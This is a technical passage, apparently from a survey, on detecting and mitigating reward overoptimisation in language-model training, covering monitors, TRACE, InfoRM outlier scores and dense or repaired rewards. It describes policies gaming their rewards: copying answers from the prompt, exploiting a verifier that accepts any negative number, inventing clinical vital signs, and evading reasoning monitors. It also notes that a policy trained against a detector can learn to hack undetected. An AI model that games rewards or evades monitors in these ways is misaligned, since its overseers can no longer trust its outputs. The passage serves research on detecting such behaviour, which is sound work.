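Developers who reward only final answers still need to know how training has changed the text that leads up to those answers. To detect changes, they can examine scores, token probabilities, internal activations or the reasoning itself. Nearly all of these methods rely on a sample of responses, so the sample size limits what they can detect.

### How many responses it takes to see a rare behaviour

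If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of a policy's responses, the chance that $n$ random responses all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, someone who reads 500 random responses has a 61% chance of seeing no examples of it.

| Responses read | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
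| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | almost 0 | 5% |

If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of responses, an evaluator needs to sample about $3/p$ responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 2,995 responses. Finding no examples in 500 responses rules out only rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

These figures assume that the reader recognises the behaviour every time. A reader who recognises it half the time needs twice as many responses. An automatic detector can also raise false alarms. If it catches every instance but also flags 1% of normal responses, then among 3,000 responses it would flag about 3 real cases and 30 normal ones, so only one flag in 11 would be correct.

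It takes more data to show that training made a behaviour more common. If training raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 responses to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 responses from each version might contain no instances from before training and three from after. But even if training had not changed the rate, all three instances would fall in the second sample by chance one time in eight.

The choice of which model to sample responses from also matters. In the set-up that Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse, a judge overrates a few bad responses that the reference model seldom writes. Suppose again that these make up one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses, and that there are 100 of them, all equally likely. A sample of 70,000 responses from the reference model would miss about half of the 100. If experts corrected the judge only on the responses they saw, the missed half would still make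 up about 92% of the optimised policy's output, at the same penalty weight as before.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling from a distribution close to the policy optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer responses. Under their assumptions, about 1,540 expert labels would find all 100 bad responses with 95% probability. The method works because optimisation has already made the bad responses common, so it helps much less with a behaviour that remains rare after training.

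### Comparing the proxy with a stronger judge

The most direct check is to score responses during training with a better judge than the proxy reward model, and see when the judge's scores stop rising with the proxy's. In 2024, Miao, Zhang and colleagues did this in *InfoRM*, using newer models than Gao and colleagues had used. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the judge, or gold model, was based on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. With a standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. The decline was worse when they reversed 25% of the preference labels used to train the proxy.

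This check catches a general loss of quality, but it can miss rare failures. If one response in 1,000 has a gold score five standard deviations below normal, the average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations. For that drop to be twice the sampling error, developers would need to score about 160,000 responses, even if they knew the earlier average exactly. Looking for individual low scores would take far fewer, since 3,000 responses would probably include at least one such failure.

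The check also misses errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, as when a gold judge gave full marks to a policy's fake platform rule. And a gold model that scores only whole responses does not show which tokens changed, since two versions of a policy can get the same gold score with very different reasoning.

Human graders can notice problems that no reward model has learned to penalise, but they are slow and expensive. For tests on real preference data, which had no gold model, Miao, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead. It judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, to cancel out any bias towards one position. The researchers warn that the wording of GPT-4's instructions still affected the win rates.

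### Tracking KL divergence

Developers can also track KL divergence, which needs no judge. They should record both the total for each response and the average per token, because one large shift barely changes the average over a long response. Recording the largest divergence at any position, and where it occurs, would help them distinguish one large shift from many small ones.

The common estimate of KL divergence can also miss a large increase in the probability of a rare token, because it uses the log ratio only for tokens that the policy wrote. Suppose training raises the probability that an agent's next command starts with a deletion from one in a million to one in 1,000. The true divergence at that position is about 0.006 nats, but in a sample with no deletions, the estimate is about −0.001 nats.

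Developers can avoid this by giving both models the same text and comparing their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The deletion's probability would then stand out even if the agent never deleted anything in the sample. Researchers used comparisons at every position to find that training had made Olmo much more likely to begin with "Okay". The method only works if the sample reaches the position where the change occurs. Many harmless tokens also have tiny probabilities that change by large factors, so developers still have to investigate whether the tokens it finds reflect hacks.

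Even an exact KL divergence doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained some policies on problems with a planted loophole and others on problems without one. KL divergence and reasoning length rose similarly in both groups.

Greater divergence can also accompany better responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared a fixed reward model with one updated during training. Policies trained against the updated model diverged further from the reference model but performed better. For Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark was 34.5% with the updated model and 28.4% with the fixed one. The paper plots divergence as a per-token average, so one cannot tell from its curves whether the extra divergence was concentrated at a few token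 positions.

### Looking for outliers in the reward

A sudden, very high proxy reward can indicate that a policy has found a flaw in the reward model, so developers can record the highest rewards and read the responses that received them. This is most useful when the reward model is unbounded, because a few extreme scores can dominate the average. The dispute over Kwa and colleagues' theorem is partly about whether training could reinforce such responses before anyone noticed them.

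The choice of baseline affects how many responses developers flag. Suppose the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution, and developers flag any response that scores more than three standard deviations above the average. They would flag about one in 740 of the reference model's own responses. If training then raised every score by two standard deviations, they would flag 16% of the policy's responses, whether or not the responses had really improved.

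Comparing each score with the current batch would avoid this, but it would miss a hack that has become widespread. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses with apologies, and the policy repeated the pattern until training collapsed. Once most responses in a batch contain an apology, a high score for apologising is no longer unusual.

With right-or-wrong rewards, there are no extreme scores to find, because every correct answer gets the same reward.

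### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model's internal activations can distinguish responses that get the same score. InfoRM, the reward model that Miao, Zhang and colleagues designed, compresses each response into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, before scoring it. Training seeks to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - w\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ is the latent representation, $Y$ is the human preference and $w$ is a weight. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts preferences, and the second penalises it for retaining other details of the text. If raters prefer informative answers, for instance, the representation should keep signs of informativeness and discard mere length.

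The researchers asked GPT-4 to identify overoptimised responses, using guidelines that covered excessive caution, straying from the user's request, and repetitive or meaningless text. In the latent space of the InfoRM reward model, most of these responses lay far from the policy's responses from before reinforcement learning. This pattern held across 16 datasets. It did not hold reliably in standard reward models, whose latent spaces are more spread out and whose outliers were not necessarily overoptimised.

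To follow this during training, the researchers group the policy's responses into clusters $C_i$ and calculate

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

The cluster separation index (CSI) is $\sum_i |C_i| \, d_i$, where $|C_i|$ is the number of responses in cluster $i$ and $d_i$ is the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest response from the model before reinforcement learning. For example, a cluster of 990 ordinary responses at a distance of 0.1 contributes 99. A cluster of ten unusual responses at a distance of 20 adds 200, so 1% of the responses can triple the index. With a standard reward model on one dataset of requests for help, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared in the latent space. One version of the method raises an alarm when the latest change exceeds ten times the average of earlier changes.

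The index can still miss isolated cases. Its clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, normally treats points with few neighbours as noise, so one or two odd responses may not form a cluster. The researchers also say that the method responds with some delay and requires running the policy on test prompts. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so any hack it missed would have counted as normal.

A later version replaces clustering with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the Mahalanobis distance,

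$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $z$ is a response's latent representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference model's representations. Dividing by the covariance makes a departure count for more in directions where reference responses vary little. If those representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. In 128 dimensions, the size that worked best in the 2024 experiments, $D^2$ averages 128, and only 1% of reference responses exceed about 168.

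The researchers flag responses beyond such a threshold and call the flagged share the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). They report that hacked responses appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets.

If the normal distribution is a good fit, the threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% on the reference model's own responses. At that rate, a widespread problem is detectable but a rare one is not. A hack in one response in 1,000 would raise the MOP from 1% to about 1.1%, an increase about the same size as the sampling error with 10,000 responses. The false-positive rate on a trained policy could also be much higher, because a good response can be unlike anything from the reference model.

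### Similarity between the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues examined the policy instead of the reward model, using its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token. They took 100 prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and for each prompt sorted responses by hand into eight that showed overoptimisation and eight normal ones. They fed each prompt and response to Llama 3 8B, averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between the averages for different responses, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

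| Pair of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both overoptimised | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

Overoptimised responses were therefore more similar to each other than to normal ones. If we treat the figures as plain cosine similarities between different responses and scale every hidden state to length 1, the centres of the two groups are about 0.72 apart. A typical overoptimised response lies 0.57 from its own centre, and a typical normal one 0.50. The groups clearly differ on average, but a detector's accuracy and false-positive rate depend on how much the groups overlap, which these averages don't determine.

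A separate test suggests that hidden states carry information about quality more generally. Across 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses, hidden states were more alike for pairs with the same label than for pairs with different labels, and the gap widened in deeper layers. However, the hidden states for the same text also changed during training, with clear differences between the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. A detector fitted at one step might therefore need refitting later.

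Averaging hidden states over a response also weakens the effect of any one token. In a 500-token response, a single changed token directly contributes 1/500 of the average, although it may also affect the hidden states of later tokens. The method is therefore better at detecting patterns that run through the whole text than an isolated bad step.

### Grading the steps

People, programs or other language models can check the intermediate steps themselves. Of these methods, only this one directly tests whether a step is sound. The studies of invalid reasoning used it to find faulty steps in reasoning that reached correct answers.

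Checking each step can catch errors in a response whose final answer is right. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a policy on prompts that included the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. One problem asks how many ways a student can arrange seven books under certain rules, and the correct answer is 48. The policy's response states that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, but that product is 96, which a calculator would show.

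Another policy learned to exploit a verifier that accepted any negative number. In one response it calculated 115,200, then put a minus sign in front of the result. Everything before the last line could pass a check for sound reasoning, so a step check would also have to test whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

A grader's errors add up in long responses. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of responses with 20 sound steps. A grader that sees only an agent's commands may also be unable to tell whether deleting a folder was part of the task.

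Grading steps also tests only what the policy wrote. A policy may copy an answer from the prompt and write a valid calculation to go with it. Every step would then be correct, even though the calculation did not produce the answer.

### Measuring how early the answer is available

Wang, Joshi and colleagues designed a method called TRACE to detect when a policy uses a loophole instead of solving the problem. It assumes that using the loophole often takes less reasoning. They cut the policy's reasoning off at several points, make it answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the proxy reward. For mathematics, they sample five answers at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning kept.

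Suppose the baker problem comes with the problem number 26, which is also the answer. The table gives made-up success rates for two responses.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the problem number | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Works out the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.325 |

Both responses end with 26 and could contain the same correct calculation. TRACE distinguishes them because the first policy could give the answer almost from the start of its response.

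Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5 models trained with planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the answer or the verifier accepted any negative number. In coding, either the prompt contained a solution or the verifier accepted any program with the keyword "else". To label hacks where the prompt gave the answer, they substituted a wrong answer and checked whether the policy then failed. For the faulty verifiers, they rescored the response with a correct verifier.

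The baselines for TRACE were monitors, larger language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it showed signs of hacking. The comparison uses F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). TRACE's F1 was over 65% higher than that of a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics and over 30% higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter monitor in coding.

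In one test, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on problems whose prompts all contained the answer, then mixed its responses to problems with and without this loophole. TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In the coding version, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8 once the policy began to exploit it.

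F1 doesn't determine the false-positive rate. If half the responses are hacks, a detector with an F1 of 0.8 could have a false-positive rate anywhere from 0% to 50%, and one that flagged every response would score 0.67. Hacks are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, so the same detector could produce far more false positives for each hack it found.

TRACE may raise false alarms on tasks where the policy needs little written reasoning even without a loophole, as with many of the tasks Yu and colleagues studied. Wang, Joshi and colleagues themselves warn about multiple-choice questions, which a policy may guess, and about policies that keep writing after they have found the answer. TRACE would also miss a policy that reaches 26 through two cancelling errors, because that policy needs most of its reasoning to get there. Finally, TRACE needs some written reasoning to cut,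 so the researchers had to leave out the 1.5-billion-parameter policy in one coding test after it stopped writing any.

Reading the reasoning may work better when the loophole takes some effort to exploit. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a direct hint such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The policy took longer to learn the loophole, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor was better at catching it because the policy had to write out the calculation. The monitor did poorly with direct hints, which required no calculation.

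### Comparing versions of a model

TRACE already compares versions of a model, because its threshold is the average score of the model before reinforcement learning. The initial model mostly succeeds on easy problems, which need little reasoning. If the trained model succeeds on harder problems with even less reasoning, Wang, Joshi and colleagues classify the response as a hack. This comparison fails if the initial model already uses the loophole, because its own hacks raise the threshold. The researchers suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems that developers believe to be free of loopholes.

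The comparison can also help developers find a loophole they didn't know about. In a training set where about a quarter of the problems contained the answer, TRACE scores separated into two groups once the policy had learned to copy the answer. The researchers gave examples from both groups to a language model, which correctly identified the problem number as the loophole. When they grouped the responses by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead, the language model did not find the loophole.

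This was an easy case because a single planted loophole affected a large share of the data. The researchers expect real loopholes to be subtler. They also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach a policy to hack while keeping its score low. Any detector may lose its value once developers use it as a training signal.

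## Rewarding intermediate steps, and other remedies

A dense reward could make it easier to assign credit to tokens and to avoid reinforcing unsound steps that lead to right answers. Whether it reduces overoptimisation depends mainly on whether it changes the total reward for each response. If the totals stay the same, the policy that maximises them also stays the same and exploits the same errors.

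### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, adds rewards at intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. Let $s_0$ be the prompt and $s_T$ the finished response. The extra rewards add up to

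$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of every finished response to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt gets the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change.

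A KL penalty doesn't change this result. The constant multiplies $e^{R/\beta}$ by the same factor for every response, and dividing by $Z$ cancels that factor.

The shaping potential must be zero when the response is complete. If it instead equalled the number of tokens written so far and kept that value at the end, shaping would add one point per token, and the policy would learn to write longer responses.

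The same reasoning applies to methods that split one final score among tokens. If the parts always add up to the original score, or to that score plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, the best policy stays the same. If the reward model scores confident wrong answers too highly, it will still do so by the same amount after the split.

### A four-token example

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the baker problem, and each word or number is one token. The correct answer is 26, but the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone. It scores the prompt alone at 0.2. We reward each token with the change it makes to the score of the text so far.

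| Response | Reward for each token, single final score | Reward for each token, split score | Total, single | Total, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps 26 are left" | 0, 0, 0, 0.6 | −0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Definitely 36 are left" | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Both totals fall by 0.2, the score of the prompt. The wrong answer still scores 0.3 more than the right one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by $e^3$, or about 20, under either reward.

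The split does change how training credits each token. Algorithms such as PPO credit a token only with rewards from that token onwards. If the potential of unfinished text is the reward model's score for it, these rewards add up to $R - \Phi(s_t)$ for token $t$. The word "are" in the first response therefore gets 0.1, whereas it would get 0.6 from the single score without a baseline. The partial scores depend only on the text already written, so they act as a baseline and can reduce noise in the gradient without changing its average.

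PPO would gain nothing from splitting the reward if its value estimates were exact. The correct value estimate for the split reward is $V - \Phi$, so the multiplier is $(R - \Phi) - (V - \Phi) = R - V$, the same as before. Splitting the reward can therefore help only when value estimates are missing or inaccurate, as they are early in training.

Faster learning can also speed up reward hacking. "Definitely" now earns 0.4 immediately, so the policy may need fewer updates to learn a confident tone. If developers keep the number of updates the same, training could pass the peak of the true reward sooner.

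### Redistributing a reward model's score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, split scores in this way. Their method runs an existing reward model on the text after every token and uses the differences as rewards:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

The method needs no new labels or changes to the reward model. The researchers note that the rewards sum to the original score minus a term for the prompt, so the optimal policy is unchanged.

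They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions from the Nectar dataset and to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The table compares PPO with and without redistribution. The GPT-4 margin is the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won against the supervised starting model, minus the percentage it lost.

| Model and task | Reward, PPO | Reward, with RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, with RED |
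|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, questions | 1.455 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions | 3.965 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions | 4.155 | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Llama 7B, summaries | 0.218 | 0.222 | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries | 1.883 | 1.986 | +59.5 | +57.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, summaries | 0.623 | 1.668 | +31.0 | +44.0 |

The proxy reward rose in all six cases. The GPT-4 margin rose substantially in three and barely changed in the others, including one where the proxy reward rose by 1.66 points. We would expect this if redistribution helps training to maximise the proxy but doesn't make the proxy more accurate. However, these results compare finished policies, so they can't show whether redistribution changed the point at which quality began to fall.

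Li and colleagues also added random noise to each token's reward and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward. Training still did better than with a single final score. This supports the claim that the reward needn't be divided accurately among tokens, as long as the total is preserved.

Preserving the total reward isn't always enough in practice. Another method divides the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly its output depends on each token. With Llama 7B on Nectar, this method reached a reward of −0.428, well below ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights are a poor measure of credit. Each token's share also depends on the whole response, including later tokens, so a token can change the rewards of earlier tokens, but PPO gives it no credit for doing so.

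In a separate experiment with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, redistribution sometimes made the balance worse. With a variant of REINFORCE on Llama 7B, it raised the average helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 but also raised the harm score from 0.852 to 2.049, so the training objective, helpfulness minus harm, fell. Redistribution leaves the optimum unchanged, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will get closer to it.

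### Rewards for sentences and segments

A token often has little meaning on its own, so some researchers reward longer pieces of text. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) divide each response into sentences and define a sentence's reward as the change in score from its start to its end. The response's score is a weighted sum of these rewards, and the reward model learns the weights from ordinary comparisons between whole responses.

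Unequal weights make this a new proxy, because they can change the total that the same text gets, and so can change which policy is best. If the weights are equal, the sum telescopes and the model reduces to one that scores whole responses, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

On a standard test of predicting human preferences, the new reward model averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a whole-response model and 76.4% for a token-level one. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each reward and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the responses. The policy trained on sentence rewards beat the one trained on whole-response rewards 58.5% of the time. Adjusting for response length reduced this to 51.4%, so much of the advantage may have come from length.

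Two other comparisons separate the effects of the reward model and the timing of its rewards. When Qiu and colleagues added up the sentence rewards and gave the total at the end, training was slower, and the resulting policy lost to the one trained with immediate rewards 55.8% of the time. When they instead split the whole-response model's score by sentence, the policy lost to their method 76.5% of the time. This suggests that splitting the score worked less well than leaving it whole, although the researchers didn't compare those two policies directly.

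They attribute the second result to the errors a model makes when it is trained on complete responses but scores incomplete ones. These errors cancel in the total but add noise to individual updates. PPO's value estimates could reduce some of this noise, which may be why a similar split helped Li and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues used a method without a value model.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, reward segments that are often shorter than a sentence. They start a new segment wherever the initial model is unsure of the next token (entropy above 1.75). They train a reward model so that the average score of a response's segments predicts which response people prefer. During reinforcement learning, they rescale each segment's score according to its position and divide it evenly among the segment's tokens.

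The table shows their results with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline.

| Unit that gets a reward | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.41% | 18.89% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 29.07% | 27.05% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 32.92% | 25.56% | 2,626 |
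| Segment | 34.53% | 31.05% | 2,257 |
| Token | 26.46% | 27.82% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best. Compared with whole-response rewards, sentence rewards raised the ordinary win rate but lowered the adjusted win rate, and they produced the longest responses. The policy seems to have exploited a preference for length. This result doesn't directly contradict Qiu and colleagues, because Yin and colleagues also split text at commas and colons and combined the scores differently.

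Rescaling by position made a larger difference than the choice of unit. Without it, the adjusted win rate for segment rewards was 19.64%, which was 11 points lower and little better than before training. The gap between segment and whole-response rewards was 4 points.

Yin and colleagues' method also has a mismatch between its two stages. The reward model learns from the average segment score, whereas the policy maximises the sum. Suppose that, after rescaling, one response has ten segments worth 0.5 each and another has 20 worth 0.4 each. The first has the higher average, but the second earns a higher total, 8 rather than 5. The researchers used response length to check for hacking, and found that segment rewards increased length only slightly. Detecting other kinds of overoptimisation would require an independent measure of quality over the course of training.

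### Penalties from a corrected response

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues train a reward model that writes text instead of a score. The model learns to write the preferred response when given the one people rejected, and to copy the preferred response when given that.

This method scores a policy's response by comparing it with the reward model's version. Each token earns +1 until the two texts first differ. From there, the reward model predicts each next token from the policy's text so far. A token that differs from the prediction gets −1, and one that matches gets 0. For example, a ten-token response that matches for six tokens and then has three mismatches and one match scores 3.

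The experiments with token penalties came closest to testing for overoptimisation, because they also measured a quality that training didn't reward. The researchers trained policies of 2 and 7 billion parameters to give safer answers and used a separate reward model to score helpfulness. PPO with an ordinary reward model taught the policies to refuse. The 7-billion-parameter policy's helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23 with ordinary PPO, but only to −4.03 with token penalties. GPT-4 also judged the answers safer with token penalties, giving them a win rate of 81% against the initial model, compared with 60% for ordinary PPO.

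Zhou and colleagues also added up the token scores and gave the policy the total at the end, which helps show whether density itself reduces hacking. The 2-billion-parameter policy's helpfulness fell from −3.45 to −9.16 with this total, compared with −4.14 when each token got its own score. Both policies had the same proxy for whole responses, so in principle they had the same optimum. The timing of the reward can therefore affect which behaviour a policy learns in a limited amount of training, but the results don't show whether the policy with token scores would have ended up in the same place with more training.

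Token penalties also kept dialogue summaries close to their original length, at 145 compared with 147 for the initial 7-billion-parameter model and 164 for ordinary PPO. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences for this task and judged the results, so it could have favoured policies that had learned its preferences.

Token rewards can also be easy to hack. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive scores, the 2-billion-parameter policy wrote nothing in 68.5% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter policy in 86%. An empty response contains no mismatches, so it gets the best possible score.

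### Rewards that add information

The methods above learn from comparisons between whole responses. They arrange that information in different ways, but the comparisons don't show whether a particular step is sound. Grading each step adds this information, so it can change which response gets the higher total score.

An answer verifier gives 1 to the response to the baker problem in which two errors cancel, the same score as a response with sound working. If a person or a language model also grades the steps, and we add half the fraction that are correct to the score, sound working gets 1.5 and the faulty response still gets 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, this raises the probability of the sound response relative to the faulty one by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, under the best policy. If one in 50 correct responses originally came from cancelling errors, the share would fall to about one in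 363. Splitting the verifier's score among tokens would have left it at one in 50.

The experiments on unsound reasoning support this distinction. Uesato and colleagues reduced faulty reasoning with a reward model that scored steps, and Kim and colleagues made chess analysis more accurate by rewarding claims that a program could check.

How trainers combine the grades can create new ways to earn reward. If they add the grades and each correct step earns 0.1, a policy can gain a point by writing "26 = 26" ten times. Averaging the grades removes the reward for length, but a policy can still dilute its mistakes. If correct steps score 1 and wrong steps score 0, two wrong steps average 0, but adding 18 trivial correct ones raises the average to 0.9. Using the lowest grade avoids both problems, but then a single correct step misgraded as wrong can give a sound response a low reward.

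Policies gave empty answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and long ones in Yin and colleagues', which shows that real policies can exploit such flaws in fine-grained rewards. Those policies were trained for chat rather than multi-step problem solving, so the results don't establish how often policies exploit graders of mathematical reasoning. A language model used as a grader may also be misled by what it reads, like the judges that gave full marks to a fake platform rule.

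### Correcting the proxy from observed behaviour

Bounded rewards and penalties on occupancy measures limit how far a policy can exploit a flawed proxy. Another approach is to find out what the policy is exploiting and correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction $g$ to a reward that a person has written:

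$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Unlike a shaping term, $g$ is meant to change the total reward and therefore the best policy. Preference-based reward repair (PBRR) repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's attempts and those of a reference policy, and updates the correction. The comparisons therefore concentrate on behaviour that the current proxy encourages.

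A preference between two attempts doesn't determine which attempt's reward to correct. Suppose the proxy gives a good attempt 5 points and a hack 8, and a person prefers the good attempt. Either raising the good attempt's reward by 4 points or lowering the hack's by 4 would fix the ranking. PBRR favours lowering the hack's reward by penalising changes to the reward of the preferred attempt. It also penalises any changes where the original proxy already ranked two attempts correctly. These penalties fade over time in case the assumptions behind them are wrong. Without them, the corrected reward overrated poor actions by the reference policy, and performance became less stable.

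The researchers tested PBRR in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. The flawed proxies included the traffic reward that led automated cars to block slip roads. In all four environments, PBRR ended up matching or beating every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and optimising the uncorrected proxy under occupancy penalties. Its policies also earned more true reward than the reference policies.

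The study tested whether the repaired rewards held up under further optimisation. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the true reward stayed the same or improved with longer training. In the insulin simulation, it eventually fell, so the repair had only delayed overoptimisation.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. By then, the corrected reward must agree with the comparisons between the two policies. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that cover every attempt either policy could make, and a particular account of how people form those preferences. In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random noise. The experiments used no language models, and the method corrects the rewards for individual transitions rather than a single final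 score, so it has not been tested on text with sparse rewards.

### Choosing which responses experts should label

Dandapanthula and colleagues keep a single score for each response and ask which responses experts should label before developers correct the judge. Let $h$ be the true reward and $r$ the corrected judge's reward. Write $J$ for the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and $\pi_f$ for the best policy under reward $f$ with penalty weight $\beta$. They prove that if experts label responses drawn from a distribution $\rho$, then

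$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r).$$

The left side is the loss from optimising the corrected judge instead of the true reward. The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of responses that experts labelled. $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under an optimised policy and its probability under $\rho$, taken over all rewards on the straight line between $r$ and $h$. If an optimised policy writes some response 1,000 times as often as $\rho$ does, $C$ is at least 1,000, so the bound on the loss can be large even when the measured error is small.

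Nobody knows $h$ in advance, so the researchers consider a whole set of plausible rewards $\mathcal{F}$. For each response, they take the highest probability that any of the corresponding policies gives it, then rescale these values to add up to 1:

$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \pi_f(y)}{Z_{\mathcal{F}}}, \qquad Z_{\mathcal{F}} = \sum_y \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \pi_f(y).$$

They call $\rho^*$ the envelope, and it gives the smallest possible worst-case ratio. For any $\rho$ with worst-case ratio $C$, the highest probability of each response is at most $C\rho(y)$, and summing over all responses gives $Z_{\mathcal{F}} \le C$. The envelope has a worst-case ratio of exactly $Z_{\mathcal{F}}$.

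Suppose there are three possible responses and two plausible policies. One policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The highest probability for each response is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively, which add up to 1.7. Dividing by this total gives the envelope's sampling probabilities, about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and its worst ratio is 1.7. Sampling from the first policy alone would give a worst ratio of 8.

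In practice, the researchers assume that the true reward is close to the current judge's, though they acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this. The envelope then depends only on the policy optimised against the current judge. Developers can train this policy, sample from it, and keep rarer responses with higher probability. The method therefore requires an extra training run against a judge known to be flawed.

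The researchers tested it on clinical notes, which Qwen3-4B wrote from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. A larger Qwen model judged how complete the notes were. Its instructions rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, so a policy could raise its score by inventing them. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, which came either from the initial model or from the envelope. The table shows averages over three runs of 128 training updates.

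| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected on the initial model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness scores rose in both trained policies, so anyone checking only the proxy would have missed the difference. Envelope sampling prevented most of the damage, but quality was only 0.007 higher than before training. GPT-5.6 Terra, not a physician, supplied both the labels and the quality scores, so an error it missed when labelling would probably have been missed when scoring too.

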